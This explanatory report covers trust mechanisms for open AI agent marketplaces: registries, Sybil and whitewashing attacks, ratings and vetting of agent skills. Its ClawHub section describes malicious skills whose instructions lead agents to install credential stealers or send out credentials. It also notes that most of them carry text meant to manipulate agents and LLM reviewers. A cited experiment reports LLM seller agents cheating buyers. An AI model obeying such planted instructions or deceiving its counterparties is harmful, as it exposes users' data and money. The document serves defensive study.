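# Reputation and trust mechanisms for AI models and agents in open marketplaces: how they work and how they fail

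## What a buyer cannot see in an open marketplace for AI

An open marketplace for AI is an online market where anyone can offer an AI model, an AI agent or an add-on for agents. An agent is a program built around a language model that plans a task, acts through software tools, checks the result and repeats the cycle, with little or no human help. The buyer is often an agent too, and it chooses and pays sellers without a person reviewing each one. Reputation and trust mechanisms are the registries, entry checks, ratings, tests, payment records and deposits that such a market uses to identify which sellers are worth paying.

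A provider is whoever offers the model, agent or add-on. Every provider has a principal, the person or organisation that controls it and keeps the gains. The buyer sees only an identity, meaning the account, address or token that a listing and its record are attached to. One principal can hold any number of identities, which causes much of the trouble in these markets.

### What is for sale, and who may list it

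Some providers sell access to hosted models, which they run on their own computers, and charge for each request. Others sell agents that take on a whole job, such as auditing a program for security holes. Others sell add-ons that a buyer's own agent installs or calls, such as a currency lookup or a set of instructions for filing expenses. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) points to models available through APIs, Hugging Face's library of downloadable models, and ClawHub, a repository of add-ons ("skills") for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. A bad add-on can do more direct damage than a bad answer because it may run inside the buyer's own system, where files and messages are stored.

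A curated marketplace has an operator who decides which listings go in and can remove them later. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a permissionless marketplace as one where agents register and trade freely without a central operator's authorisation. Riley wants more curation because no filter will catch every harmful add-on, so somebody should list the ones people can trust. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues against this that human reviewers cannot keep pace with the number of services, and that a curated list leaves everyone dependent on one authority's judgment. In practice, the two arrangements coexist. Anyone can take payments over x402, a payment protocol described below, while a directory called x402 Bazaar is *Anduin*'s example of a curated list. When no operator vets the listings, buyers have to do the checking themselves. *Risks and controls for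 multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, advises organisations to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first.

The latest counts of agents and payments are large, but the sums paid are small. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based AI markets by October 2026, and over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. Ramji and colleagues assembled a dataset of 66.1 million payments, made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. These payments totaled $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent and the average about nine cents, and the average provider received roughly $120 over the five months. The buyers and providers in this dataset are blockchain addresses, so one principal may account for many of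 them.

The number of registered identities can also overstate the number of working agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) crawled every registration under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service address. Multiplying those shares by their totals (32,343, 90,145 and 50,985) gives about 12,000 reachable agents out of 173,000, or 7%, though a live address shows only that something responds there, not that the agent works.

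### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent receives a forty-page supply contract in German and needs it in English by the afternoon. The agent searches a registry, a public list of identities with their declared capabilities and addresses, and finds thirty providers of legal translation.

A buyer can learn very little about the quality of an AI agent or tool from its published description, because a careful provider and a careless one can publish identical descriptions. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets an agent publish a card listing its skills, and lets other agents find it, message it and hand it tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, gives each tool a name, a description and a fixed format for its inputs and outputs. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes both A2A and MCP addresses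 among the services that registered agents declare. These formats cover how to request a service, but *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) found no field in them for how often the answers are right, which inputs reduce accuracy, what evidence supports a claimed capability or when the claim expires.

The agent picks a provider, perhaps the cheapest, and sends it the contract. The provider's server replies with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the authorisation to a blockchain to transfer stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency, here mostly the dollar) to the provider, without anyone entering a card number. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes this payment method, called x402,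 which launched in May 2025.

A minute later an English contract arrives. It reads well, but clause 14 caps the buyer's liability where the German caps the seller's. Mittal describes a similar case, in which an agent hires another to summarise indemnification clauses and gets back clean legal prose that muddles who indemnifies whom, with no error message or timeout. Mittal calls this kind of failure "confident-wrong". Ordinary fault handling misses it because retries and timeouts only help when something visibly breaks.

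Checking the work can be expensive or inconclusive. Having a contract translated again costs as much as the first translation. The second provider may also run a model with much the same training data, and Mittal points out that such agents tend to fail on the same inputs in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Paying an evaluator can cost far more than the job. Ramji and colleagues give $1.00 as an example of a minimum threshold for evaluation, while typical payments are $0.01. A code audit is a little easier to check, since the buyer can try to reproduce any bug the auditor reports. But if the audit reports no bugs, the buyer can't tell whether the auditor read all of the code or none of it.

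Subcontracting makes the problem worse. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, delivers a correct final result only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the result. Both assumptions are rough, but chaining agents does lower reliability.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

The buyer of the translation did not know two things. The first was how capable the provider was, a problem of hidden information that economists call adverse selection. The second was whether the provider made any effort on this particular contract, a problem of hidden action, or moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents, starting from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars and the "lemons" among them.

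An invented example shows how adverse selection works. Suppose a correct translation is worth $10 to the buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. Half of the providers are right 95% of the time and spend $8 a job. The other half are right 60% of the time and spend $2. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects to get 10 × (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = $7.75 of value and will pay no more than that. At that price the careful providers lose money, so they leave. Buyers eventually learn that the remaining providers are right 60% of the time, and the most they will pay drops to $6. Buyers and careful providers would both gain from trading at $9, but buyers cannot tell from any listing which providers are careful.

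Mittal goes further and claims that a market which takes listings at face value has only one stable outcome, the bad one. This stronger claim also relies on careful providers having a reason to switch methods. If careful work cost $7 instead of $8, they could stay in business at $7.75. But they could earn more by switching to the $2 method and charging the same price, and no buyer would know.

Once a provider has passed the entrance tests, the problem is moral hazard. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) describes two choices that affect quality, which model the provider calls and how much effort it spends verifying the answer. Both cost money, and neither is visible in the output, so the provider can later switch to a weaker model and verify less without the buyer seeing the change.

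Suppose the careful provider spends $5 of its $8 on a second pass over the text, skipping that pass lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, and buyers notice one wrong translation in ten. Skipping saves $5 for certain and raises the chance of a complaint by 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5 percentage points. The provider therefore loses money on average by skipping only if a complaint costs it more than 5 / 0.015, or about $333. Lost future business could in principle cost that much. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, the threat of losing later profits keeps the provider verifying.

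*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services in which the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the treatment. Four sellers traded with four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. A full treatment cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and fixed only the small one. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the buyer. In theory, selfish sellers under no constraints always give the cheap treatment, and the whole market earns 12 units a round, compared with 24 if sellers treat buyers honestly.

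Over 16 rounds, most of the AI buyers learned to trade, but they based their decisions on how low the prices were and ignored what a seller stood to gain from each treatment. Sellers with default or self-interested instructions kept cheating, while those instructed to care about other players' payoffs rarely did. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. The experiment used one model, which is no longer new, and each buyer remembered only its own dealings, so the result doesn't show what public ratings would do. Still, it suggests that buyers' agents may not detect dishonest sellers without help, and the operator of an open market can't control the instructions strangers give to their agents.

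### One principal, many identities

A complaint can cost $333 only if it sticks to somebody. Two old tricks prevent that, and both rely on cheap identities.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to pose as many independent parties. Suppose our careless translator opens forty buyer accounts, and each account pays a cent for a translation and leaves a top rating. The translator is paying itself, so the campaign costs only the transaction fees, and the next buyer sees forty top ratings that appear to come from different customers.

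*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for an attack in which one party poses as many members of a peer-to-peer network. These networks guard against bad members by spreading copies of data or work over several computers, which fails if all the copies end up with one attacker. A computer on such a network knows strangers only by their messages, so two identities can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something one machine could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass for ten members. If the tests do not all run simultaneously, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass for any number. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help either, because enough fakes can vouch for more fakes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority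 to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

Douceur also worked out that if each attacker can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of bad participants. For example, if each attacker has twenty accounts, a rating system that can survive 10% false raters breaks down once about 0.5% of its participants are dishonest.

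The other trick is whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. After the problem with clause 14, the translator's rating falls to two stars. The translator abandons the account, and the next morning the same software is back on the market with no record.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed what happens when people can easily change their names online, with eBay and online support groups in mind. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2. With permanent names, later partners punish a known cheat, so players do better by being honest. With free name changes, a player can cheat, collect 2, and return as a newcomer to do it again. The defence is to treat every newcomer badly until it has "paid its dues" by cooperating.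 The paper proved that no equilibrium does much better once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes. This defence penalises honest newcomers too. An entry fee would let others trust them sooner, but it would exclude those who expect to earn little.

Human sellers have always been able to do both things, with some trouble. Gatta and colleagues list the constraints on them on a conventional platform: a retained transaction history, a verified payment method or business credential, and sometimes legal liability. An agent with a permissionless identity may have none of these, and software can create, run and coordinate its replacements. Xiong and colleagues found a single Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents. One script can also write all the reviews that forty paid people would otherwise each have to write.

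Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of nearly 90 each. Running 90 agents is not fraud in itself, but anyone who counted each agent as a separate person would greatly overestimate how many people were involved.

### The signals a market can use

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes reputation as both a source of information about ability and a way to discipline conduct. The signals available to a market vary in how well they serve each purpose. Registration serves neither, but it provides the identity that the other signals are attached to.

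| Signal | What the buyer gets | Which hidden fact it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry in a public list, with a claimed capability and an address | Neither by itself |
| Vetting | The outcome of checks made before a listing goes live | Capability, at the time of entry |
| Ratings | The opinions of earlier buyers | Both, if those buyers were real and could judge the work |
| Test scores | Results on tasks with known answers or an agreed way of scoring | Capability, on the day of the test |
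| Payment history | Who paid the provider, how much and how often | Both, indirectly, since real customers who return were probably content |
| Deposits | Money the provider loses after proven misconduct | Effort, if somebody can prove the misconduct |

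## Registering: what an entry in a registry proves

The purchasing agent with the German contract found thirty legal translators in a registry and hired one. In selection by registration, the buyer filters a list by declared capability and picks a match. This takes almost no effort, but it relies entirely on what providers write about themselves.

New search services would make the filtering easier. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) points out that most language models choose a tool by reading every available description, which stops working once there are thousands. It proposes using a separate search service instead. Each provider publishes a description on its own domain, the service indexes it, and the buyer's agent sends the service a query. The service could also consider who published a listing and how people use it. If it ranks listings by their descriptions alone, a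 provider can rank well just by writing a good one.

Descriptions are also a poor way to tell agents apart. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents registered under ERC-8004, but only 14,530 distinct texts among them. About two-thirds of those agents advertised trading or related financial services. A buyer filtering for a trading agent would get roughly 66,000 matches, most with descriptions written from the same two templates.

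### One registration under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, where anyone can read their records. Its Identity Registry is a single contract on each chain. Our translator would take four steps to get listed there.

1. It calls the registry's "register" function from a blockchain account and pays the transaction fee. The registry mints a token of the kind people use for digital collectibles (an NFT), gives it the next free number and records the account as its owner. The agent's full identifier combines the chain, the registry's address and this number, so agent 500 on Base is a different agent from number 500 on Ethereum.
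2. It writes a registration file with a name, a description and an image, and stores the file's address in the token. The file can sit on a website or on IPFS, a storage network that locates files by their content, or the provider can write it directly into the token's address field. The provider can also leave the field blank and fill it in later.
3. In the file, it declares its services, each with a type and an address, such as an A2A card or an MCP server. It can also list the kinds of trust evidence it supports. If it lists none, the entry only helps buyers find the agent.
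4. It names a payout wallet. The registry starts with the owner's own address and accepts a different wallet only with a signature from that wallet.

Nobody reviews the file. According to a draft of the standard on Ethereum's site, the protocol cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. A buyer can, however, check that the file and the token belong together, because the file should list the agent's number and registry. Without that check, a stranger could mint a token and point it at somebody else's file.

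The Reputation Registry stores clients' reports but computes no official score from them. Each report contains the client's address, a number, how many decimal places the number has, and up to two tags naming what the number measures. If a client withdraws a report, the registry marks it as withdrawn but keeps it visible. Longer evidence, such as proof of payment, goes in a separate file, though almost none of the reports so far include any.

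The Validation Registry records independent checks of particular jobs. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies a pointer to the work and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the work. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100 and can attach evidence.

Buyers can't rely on the Validation Registry yet. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), the official contracts run on more than twenty networks, but as of 9 September 2026 they covered only identity and reputation. The developers had withdrawn the Validation Registry to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments, hardware that can prove what code it ran. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, an index of the contracts, showed the registry running only on test networks at the end of April. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts adapted for the Filecoin network, still includes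 the registry's code, with a warning that this part of the specification will change. Singh, who writes for a company selling blockchain infrastructure, says teams that need validation now arrange it through specific suppliers.

The standard is still a draft, and its design has already changed. In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) identified each agent by a web domain and a blockchain address. It also required clients to register, and a provider had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. The later draft on Ethereum's site replaced the domain with a token and stopped requiring clients to register, but kept the authorisation. The contracts launched in January 2026 don't require authorisation, so any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and the operators the owner has appointed. Under the earlier rule, a provider could have refused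 to authorise clients who seemed likely to complain. Removing it fixed that problem but also let anyone with a spare address leave feedback.

### What 173,473 registrations contained

Xiong and colleagues' crawl of the three chains covered everything since launch in late January and early February. Their main findings differ a lot by chain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
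| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Registered in batches | 48% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

On Ethereum and Base, the most common problem is a blank entry. On BNB Smart Chain, most entries have a proper file, but the file lists no service a buyer could call. The paper's abstract describes the services in the fourth row as live, but its classification is based only on whether the file declares one. Some of the services advertised by the roughly 12,000 agents in that row may therefore never have answered a request. A buyer drawing entries at random would need about fourteen tries to find one such agent.

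ASPERN, a commercial dashboard, reports that about 26% of the agent hosts it probed answered (683 of 2,579). These aren't necessarily the same agents, and one host can serve many of them, so this is only rough evidence that declared addresses are often dead.

An entry that is still blank a week after minting will probably stay blank. Among agents whose owners added a file after minting, 92% on Ethereum, 93% on BNB Smart Chain and about 84% on Base got it within a day.

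On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents, and on both Ethereum and Base, 1% of wallets own more than half. Some of this concentration has an innocent explanation, because a wallet with hundreds of agents may belong to a platform that runs none of them. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents for its users, received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Olas, another platform, keeps 605 tokens, each linked to a separate service, in a single contract.

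Most wallets on BNB Smart Chain hold few agents, so the chain looks much healthier by this measure, but wallets are free and a principal can spread its agents over any number of them. One unlabelled account on that chain received 3,200 tokens in single registrations. The number of wallets publishing nearly identical trading descriptions suggests shared software and possibly shared owners, though the ownership data can't confirm either.

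Xiong and colleagues accept that a provider may want to reserve an identity before its agent is ready, but they object that the registry doesn't distinguish reserved identities from working ones. As a result, every search tool has to invent its own check or go without one. They recommend adding a standard liveness test to ERC-8004. Search tools would hide agents that fail it and attach no reputation to them.

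The recommendation cites two existing signals, whether the file's address works and whether the file follows the standard. A test with only those two conditions would let through 83% of the registrations on BNB Smart Chain, where only 4% declare a service. An operator should also require a declared service and send it a request. A separate proposal on Ethereum's site, which comes closer to this, would require the agent's web address to respond with a valid security certificate and its wallet to have past transactions. The wallet condition adds little, because a provider can create transactions by sending money between its own wallets.

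### Proving a domain or a legal identity

An ERC-8004 entry proves that whoever made it controlled a private key, the secret number used to sign for a blockchain account. Anyone can generate keys for free, so the proof mainly helps a returning buyer tell that the same key still controls the entry.

The official MCP Registry, a public list of tool servers, ties each name to a domain or code account that the publisher has shown it controls. Publishers usually prove control of a domain by putting an agreed text at a fixed address on it, which an outsider could not do. ERC-8004 has an optional version of this check. Chain.Love explains that a provider can host a file on its domain confirming the link to its agent, and a buyer can fetch the file to check that link.

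The registry does not make that comparison itself. A smart contract can't load a web page, and the first draft left the check to users to avoid relying on an outside service to report the page's contents. Someone in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that anybody could then register a non-existent agent at someone else's domain. A buyer would discover this only by checking the domain and finding the file missing.

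Proving control of a domain helps most when the buyer already knows the firm behind it. If a manufacturer has used a translation agency for years, proof that an agent belongs to the agency's domain rules out an impostor. The buyer learns very little from an unfamiliar domain, since anyone can buy one for a few dollars. An impostor who buys a misspelled copy of the agency's domain would also pass the test, because the impostor controls that domain.

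Legal identity is harder to replace. A market could hire a verification company to check an applicant's passport or entry in a company register, then sign a statement linking that person or firm to the agent's key. The buyer would then know whom to sue, and the market would know whom to ban. Friedman and Resnick proposed a more private scheme in their 2001 paper. An intermediary verifies each person and issues them one identifier per market. Encryption prevents even the intermediary from matching the identifier to the name, so the market can confirm that each person has only one identifier without learning who they are.

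Even a confirmed owner may not have approved what the agent is doing. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004* warned against treating identity as authority. Proof that an agent belongs to a manufacturer does not show that the manufacturer allowed it to sign a $50,000 contract. Showing this requires a separate authorisation that states what the agent may do and up to what amount.

None of these entries shows that the provider is competent or honest. The translator that reversed clause 14 could hold a valid key, own its domain and pass a passport check.

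### Why free renaming makes newcomers pay

Registration can still discourage cheating, because it sets the price of a new identity. Friedman and Resnick conclude that when new identities are free, buyers have to treat all newcomers badly, including honest ones, because a cheat can escape any worse treatment by registering again as a newcomer.

In the translation example, a complaint had to cost the translator $333 to make skipping the second pass unprofitable. If registration is free, the translator can respond to a complaint by registering again, so starting over as a newcomer has to cost it $333. If buyers paid newcomers $4 less per job than established providers, the discount would have to last 84 jobs. At an established price of $9, a careful newcomer would earn $5 for each of those jobs and spend $8 doing it.

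An entry fee of $333 would have the same effect on cheats, and buyers could trust newcomers from the first day. Some networks charge for entry, including Bittensor, which pays providers for AI work. But the average provider in Ramji and colleagues' payment data received about $120 over five months, and many honest providers with similar income would never earn back a $333 fee.

Honest mistakes make either penalty worse. The careful translator gets 5% of its jobs wrong and buyers notice one error in ten, so it draws a complaint about once in 200 jobs. If one complaint ruins an identity and a new identity costs $333, which is enough to stop the cheating, each job costs about $1.67 more, or $9.67 in total. A translation that is right 95% of the time is worth only $9.50 to the buyer, so the careful translator can no longer trade at a profit and this market closes.

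The operator can avoid that by acting on the rate of complaints instead of the first complaint. Over 200 jobs, the careful translator should receive about one complaint and the careless one about four. Chance can sometimes hide a gap that small, and a provider with only twenty jobs has hardly been tested.

If each person can register only one identity, a provider with a bad record can't switch to a new one. Buyers can then treat newcomers well without charging them anything. But somebody has to check every applicant, people without accepted documents can't register, and a provider that fails early can't start afresh after improving. Cheats can also pay other people to register on their behalf.

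One person can own several companies, so checking an AI business's company papers doesn't limit anyone to one identity unless the market also finds out who owns each company. A limit of one agent each would shut out the many principals who have good reasons to run dozens, so it makes more sense to let them register many agents and connect all of those to one record.

ERC-8004 has no such limit, and its records don't follow a provider from chain to chain. Singh notes that an agent registered on Base starts from zero on Arbitrum, another network. A provider with bad ratings on one chain can therefore register on another with none. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes letting an owner link its registrations on different chains to one main account, where penalties would stay even if the owner later removed the link. Linking would be voluntary, so a principal could still open a second main account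 and link nothing to it.

### Buying an established record

A provider with a bad record may be able to buy an identity with a better one instead of starting from zero. ERC-8004 identities are ordinary tokens, so an owner can sell one along with its ratings. When a token is transferred, the registry protects payments by clearing the payout wallet, and the new owner has to prove control of a wallet again. Singh advises buyers to check for changes of ownership before trusting an agent's history.

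Transfers have honest uses too. A firm may sell its translation business, or move its agent to a new account because it fears someone has stolen the old key. Platforms such as Nookplot register agents and then hand them to their users. A reasonable rule is to give full weight only to ratings that clients left after the last transfer. A platform's users would typically lose no ratings under this rule, because the tokens they receive don't have any yet.

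The rule fails if the seller hands over the private key, because the token stays at the same address and the blockchain records no sale. Someone who has passed a passport check can rent out an account in the same way. This also limits the penalty for cheating to the price of a replacement record. If being a newcomer costs $333 but an established record sells for $50, a cheater can buy a replacement for $50.

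An agent can change without being sold. The owner can point the token at a new registration file, which leaves a trace on the blockchain. If the file sits on a website, as it does for 27% of all agents registered on Base, the owner can edit it without leaving a trace. The owner can also put a different model behind the same service address without changing the file. A buyer reading last month's ratings would see the same name, number and owner, but might get a different translator.

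## Vetting at registration: what checks catch and what they miss

A registry entry ties a listing to a key or a domain, while vetting checks the listing itself before buyers can use it. The best evidence on how well vetting works comes from skills, the add-ons that agents install, because one marketplace let in hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026 and then publicly added checks.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

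People run the OpenClaw assistant on their own computers and get skills for it from ClawHub. Each skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that tells the agent how to do a task. Some folders also contain scripts. When the agent decides that a skill fits the job, it reads the file and follows it, using whatever access the user has given it.

At first, publishing a skill took only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Around the same time, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, confirmed 341 (12%) as malicious. Koi attributed 335 of those to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

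A typical ClawHavoc skill posed as a useful tool, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Its instructions looked professional but included a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, login keys for other machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, it was a program that records keystrokes. Many of these skills contained only directions to the malware, which makes them hard for a virus scanner to catch.

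Of the other six skills, two hid a backdoor in working code for searching a prediction market, three used a fake login program, and one, a weather tool, sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

Other counts of malicious skills vary widely. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites another team that had already found at least 1,184 by 5 February. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76, because its researchers counted only cases they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to review every flag. Riley cites estimates of 12–20%. The market was growing so fast that one week's share is not a reliable estimate for the next.

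The 1,184 skills came from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. A limit of five skills per new account would have forced that publisher to open 136 accounts. Accounts were free, so the limit would not have stopped a determined attacker, but 136 new accounts uploading similar files are easier to notice.

Within days, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. Automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, followed. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the market computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no earlier analysis, the market uploads the whole skill, and a language model examines what it does. The market automatically approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also re-scans every active skill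 daily.

In June, OpenClaw described a further vetting step developed with NVIDIA. A language model now weighs the results of three scanners and the publisher's history, then labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Each skill also gets a public card showing where it came from and what it can do.

### Seven checks, from cheap to expensive

Marketplaces publish almost nothing about what vetting costs, so the costs below are rough estimates.

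| Check | Can catch | Cannot catch | Cost per listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity and signature | Impostors, altered files | Dishonest publishers, stolen accounts | Under 1 cent for a signature, a few dollars for a passport check |
| Known-malware scan | Malware that security firms recognise | New malware, harmful instructions in plain language | Under 1 cent |
| Static code analysis | Risky commands, exposed passwords | What the code is for | Under 1 cent |
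| Review by a language model | Mismatches between description and contents | Anything outside the files | 10 cents |
| Trial run in a sandbox | Harmful actions during the trial | Harm that the trial does not trigger | $2.50 |
| Capability test | Poor work | Bad intentions, less effort later | $5 |
| Human review | Inadequate disclosure, breaches of policy | Well-hidden code, later changes | $32 |

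The estimate for a language-model review assumes 20,000 tokens (word fragments) at $5 per million. The estimate for a sandbox trial assumes 500,000 tokens for an agent that tries the skill on several tasks. For the capability test, the $5,000 cost of writing the test is divided among 1,000 applicants. The estimate for human review assumes about 40 minutes per skill at $50 an hour. The time is based on *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), for which Liu, Wang and colleagues spent two person-months labelling 500 skills and tuning their scanner.

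A file's digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. It can expose a fake copy of a known publisher's skill, but a criminal can sign malware with their own key. An attacker can also take over a trusted publisher's account. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes a malicious release of Nx Console, a code editor add-on, that carried a verified-publisher badge. The add-on had about 2.2 million installs, and GitHub's security chief named the malicious release as the source of an intrusion.

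Known-malware scans are easy to run and good at recognising old threats. VirusTotal, for example, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. But *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a fifth of ClawHub's 67,453 skills came with any file besides SKILL.md, and only a tenth included code, so for most listings an antivirus engine can examine only a page of instructions.

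Model repositories such as Hugging Face have a related problem, because some model file formats can run code when a user loads the model. A download that looks like a set of numbers can therefore install malware. OpenClaw says VirusTotal protects Hugging Face by looking up file fingerprints, but these lookups identify only exact copies of known bad files. A repository can avoid the danger of hidden code by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code. That would not show whether the model works well or whether someone has trained it to misbehave.

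Static analysis searches code and text for dangerous patterns without running anything. On ClawHub, the most common findings were commands that could run other programs, code that reads credentials, and passwords left in the files. The weakness of this method is that legitimate tools do many of the same things. For example, a backup tool and malware that steals data both read private files and send them to another computer.

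A language model can compare a skill's stated purpose with the instructions in its files. ClawHub uses NVIDIA's SkillSpector for this, and it flagged 49% of all skills, including a third of those that ClawHub's final review rated clean. One skill that was flagged but rated clean copied meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. Koc and colleagues considered the warning correct but the skill acceptable, because its description openly disclosed this behavior. ClawHub therefore shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and doesn't block skills because of them.

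The author of a skill can also write text meant to influence the reviewer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that 91% of the malicious skills in the ClawHub campaign contained instructions designed to manipulate an agent. A language-model reviewer reads the same text, so the operator should give the reviewer no power to act and never let its approval override another scanner's warning.

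Liu and colleagues used static analysis and language-model classifiers to examine 31,132 skills collected from two other marketplaces in December 2025. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. They counted deliberate theft, careless code and risky habits, such as not specifying the exact version of outside software a skill uses, as vulnerabilities, and their scanner couldn't reliably distinguish between them. Patterns in 5.2% of the skills strongly suggested malicious intent. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability. Security-testing tools had the highest rate, 67%, partly because they imitate attacks for legitimate reasons.

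A sandbox is an isolated computer where an agent can safely use the skill. The operator fills it with fake passwords and documents, then records what the skill opens and where it sends data. The weather tool that stole credentials would have failed this test quickly. Koc and colleagues call such trials the most accurate signal but say they are difficult to run on every listing in a large market.

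None of these checks shows whether a harmless provider does good work. An operator could test the legal translators from the earlier example on 20 contract clauses with known answers and require at least 17 correct translations. A translator with 95% accuracy would pass 98% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy less than 2% of the time. But a translator that does a second pass during the test and skips it for customers would still be admitted. A later section covers what happens when markets use such tests as lasting scores.

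Human reviewers are most useful for decisions about purpose and policy. One ClawHub skill openly promoted ways of getting past websites' bot detection, and its final verdict was malicious. The skill might not harm the person installing it, but the market can reasonably refuse to distribute it. Reviewing every skill this way is impractical, because at the pace of Liu and colleagues, one person would need more than 22 years to check all 67,453 skills once.

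### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a market has 10,000 listings and 3% of them are malicious. Its scanner detects 90% of malicious listings and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 755 flags, about 36%, are correct. Harmless listings are so much more common that a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than there are malicious listings. If the operator blocks everything flagged, 485 honest publishers lose their listings. Having people review all the flags would take about three person-months and cost around $24,000.

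The scanner is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious listings from 3% of the market to 0.3% of the listings it doesn't flag. But when fewer listings are malicious, a smaller share of its flags are correct. If only 0.3% of the original listings were malicious, the same scanner would catch 27 of them and wrongly flag about 499 others, so just 5% of its flags would be correct.

A scanner's published accuracy can mislead an operator whose market has a different share of vulnerable skills. Liu and colleagues report that their scanner found 82.5% of vulnerable skills and that 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable. If a quarter of their test sample was vulnerable, as in the market as a whole, those figures imply that the scanner wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the skills that weren't vulnerable. In a market where only 3% of skills were vulnerable, about 36% of the same scanner's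 flags would be correct.

ClawHub's data show the same problem, though less precisely. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, the market's final review classified only 150 (3%) as malicious, 3,228 as suspicious and 1,847 as clean. These verdicts are not a reliable standard for judging VirusTotal, because a language model produced them using VirusTotal's results as evidence. Koc and colleagues also have not released the human labels they have for some malicious skills.

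A second scanner helps, but the operator has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the second scanner is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently of it.

| Rule | Malicious listings caught | Harmless listings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either scanner objects | 297 | 946 | 24% |
| Flag only if both object | 243 | 24 | 91% |

The operator could sensibly block listings that both scanners flag and hold those that only one flags for human review. Reviewing the roughly 975 single-flag listings would take about four person-months. About 24 publishers would still be wrongly blocked, so the operator would need to give them a way to appeal.

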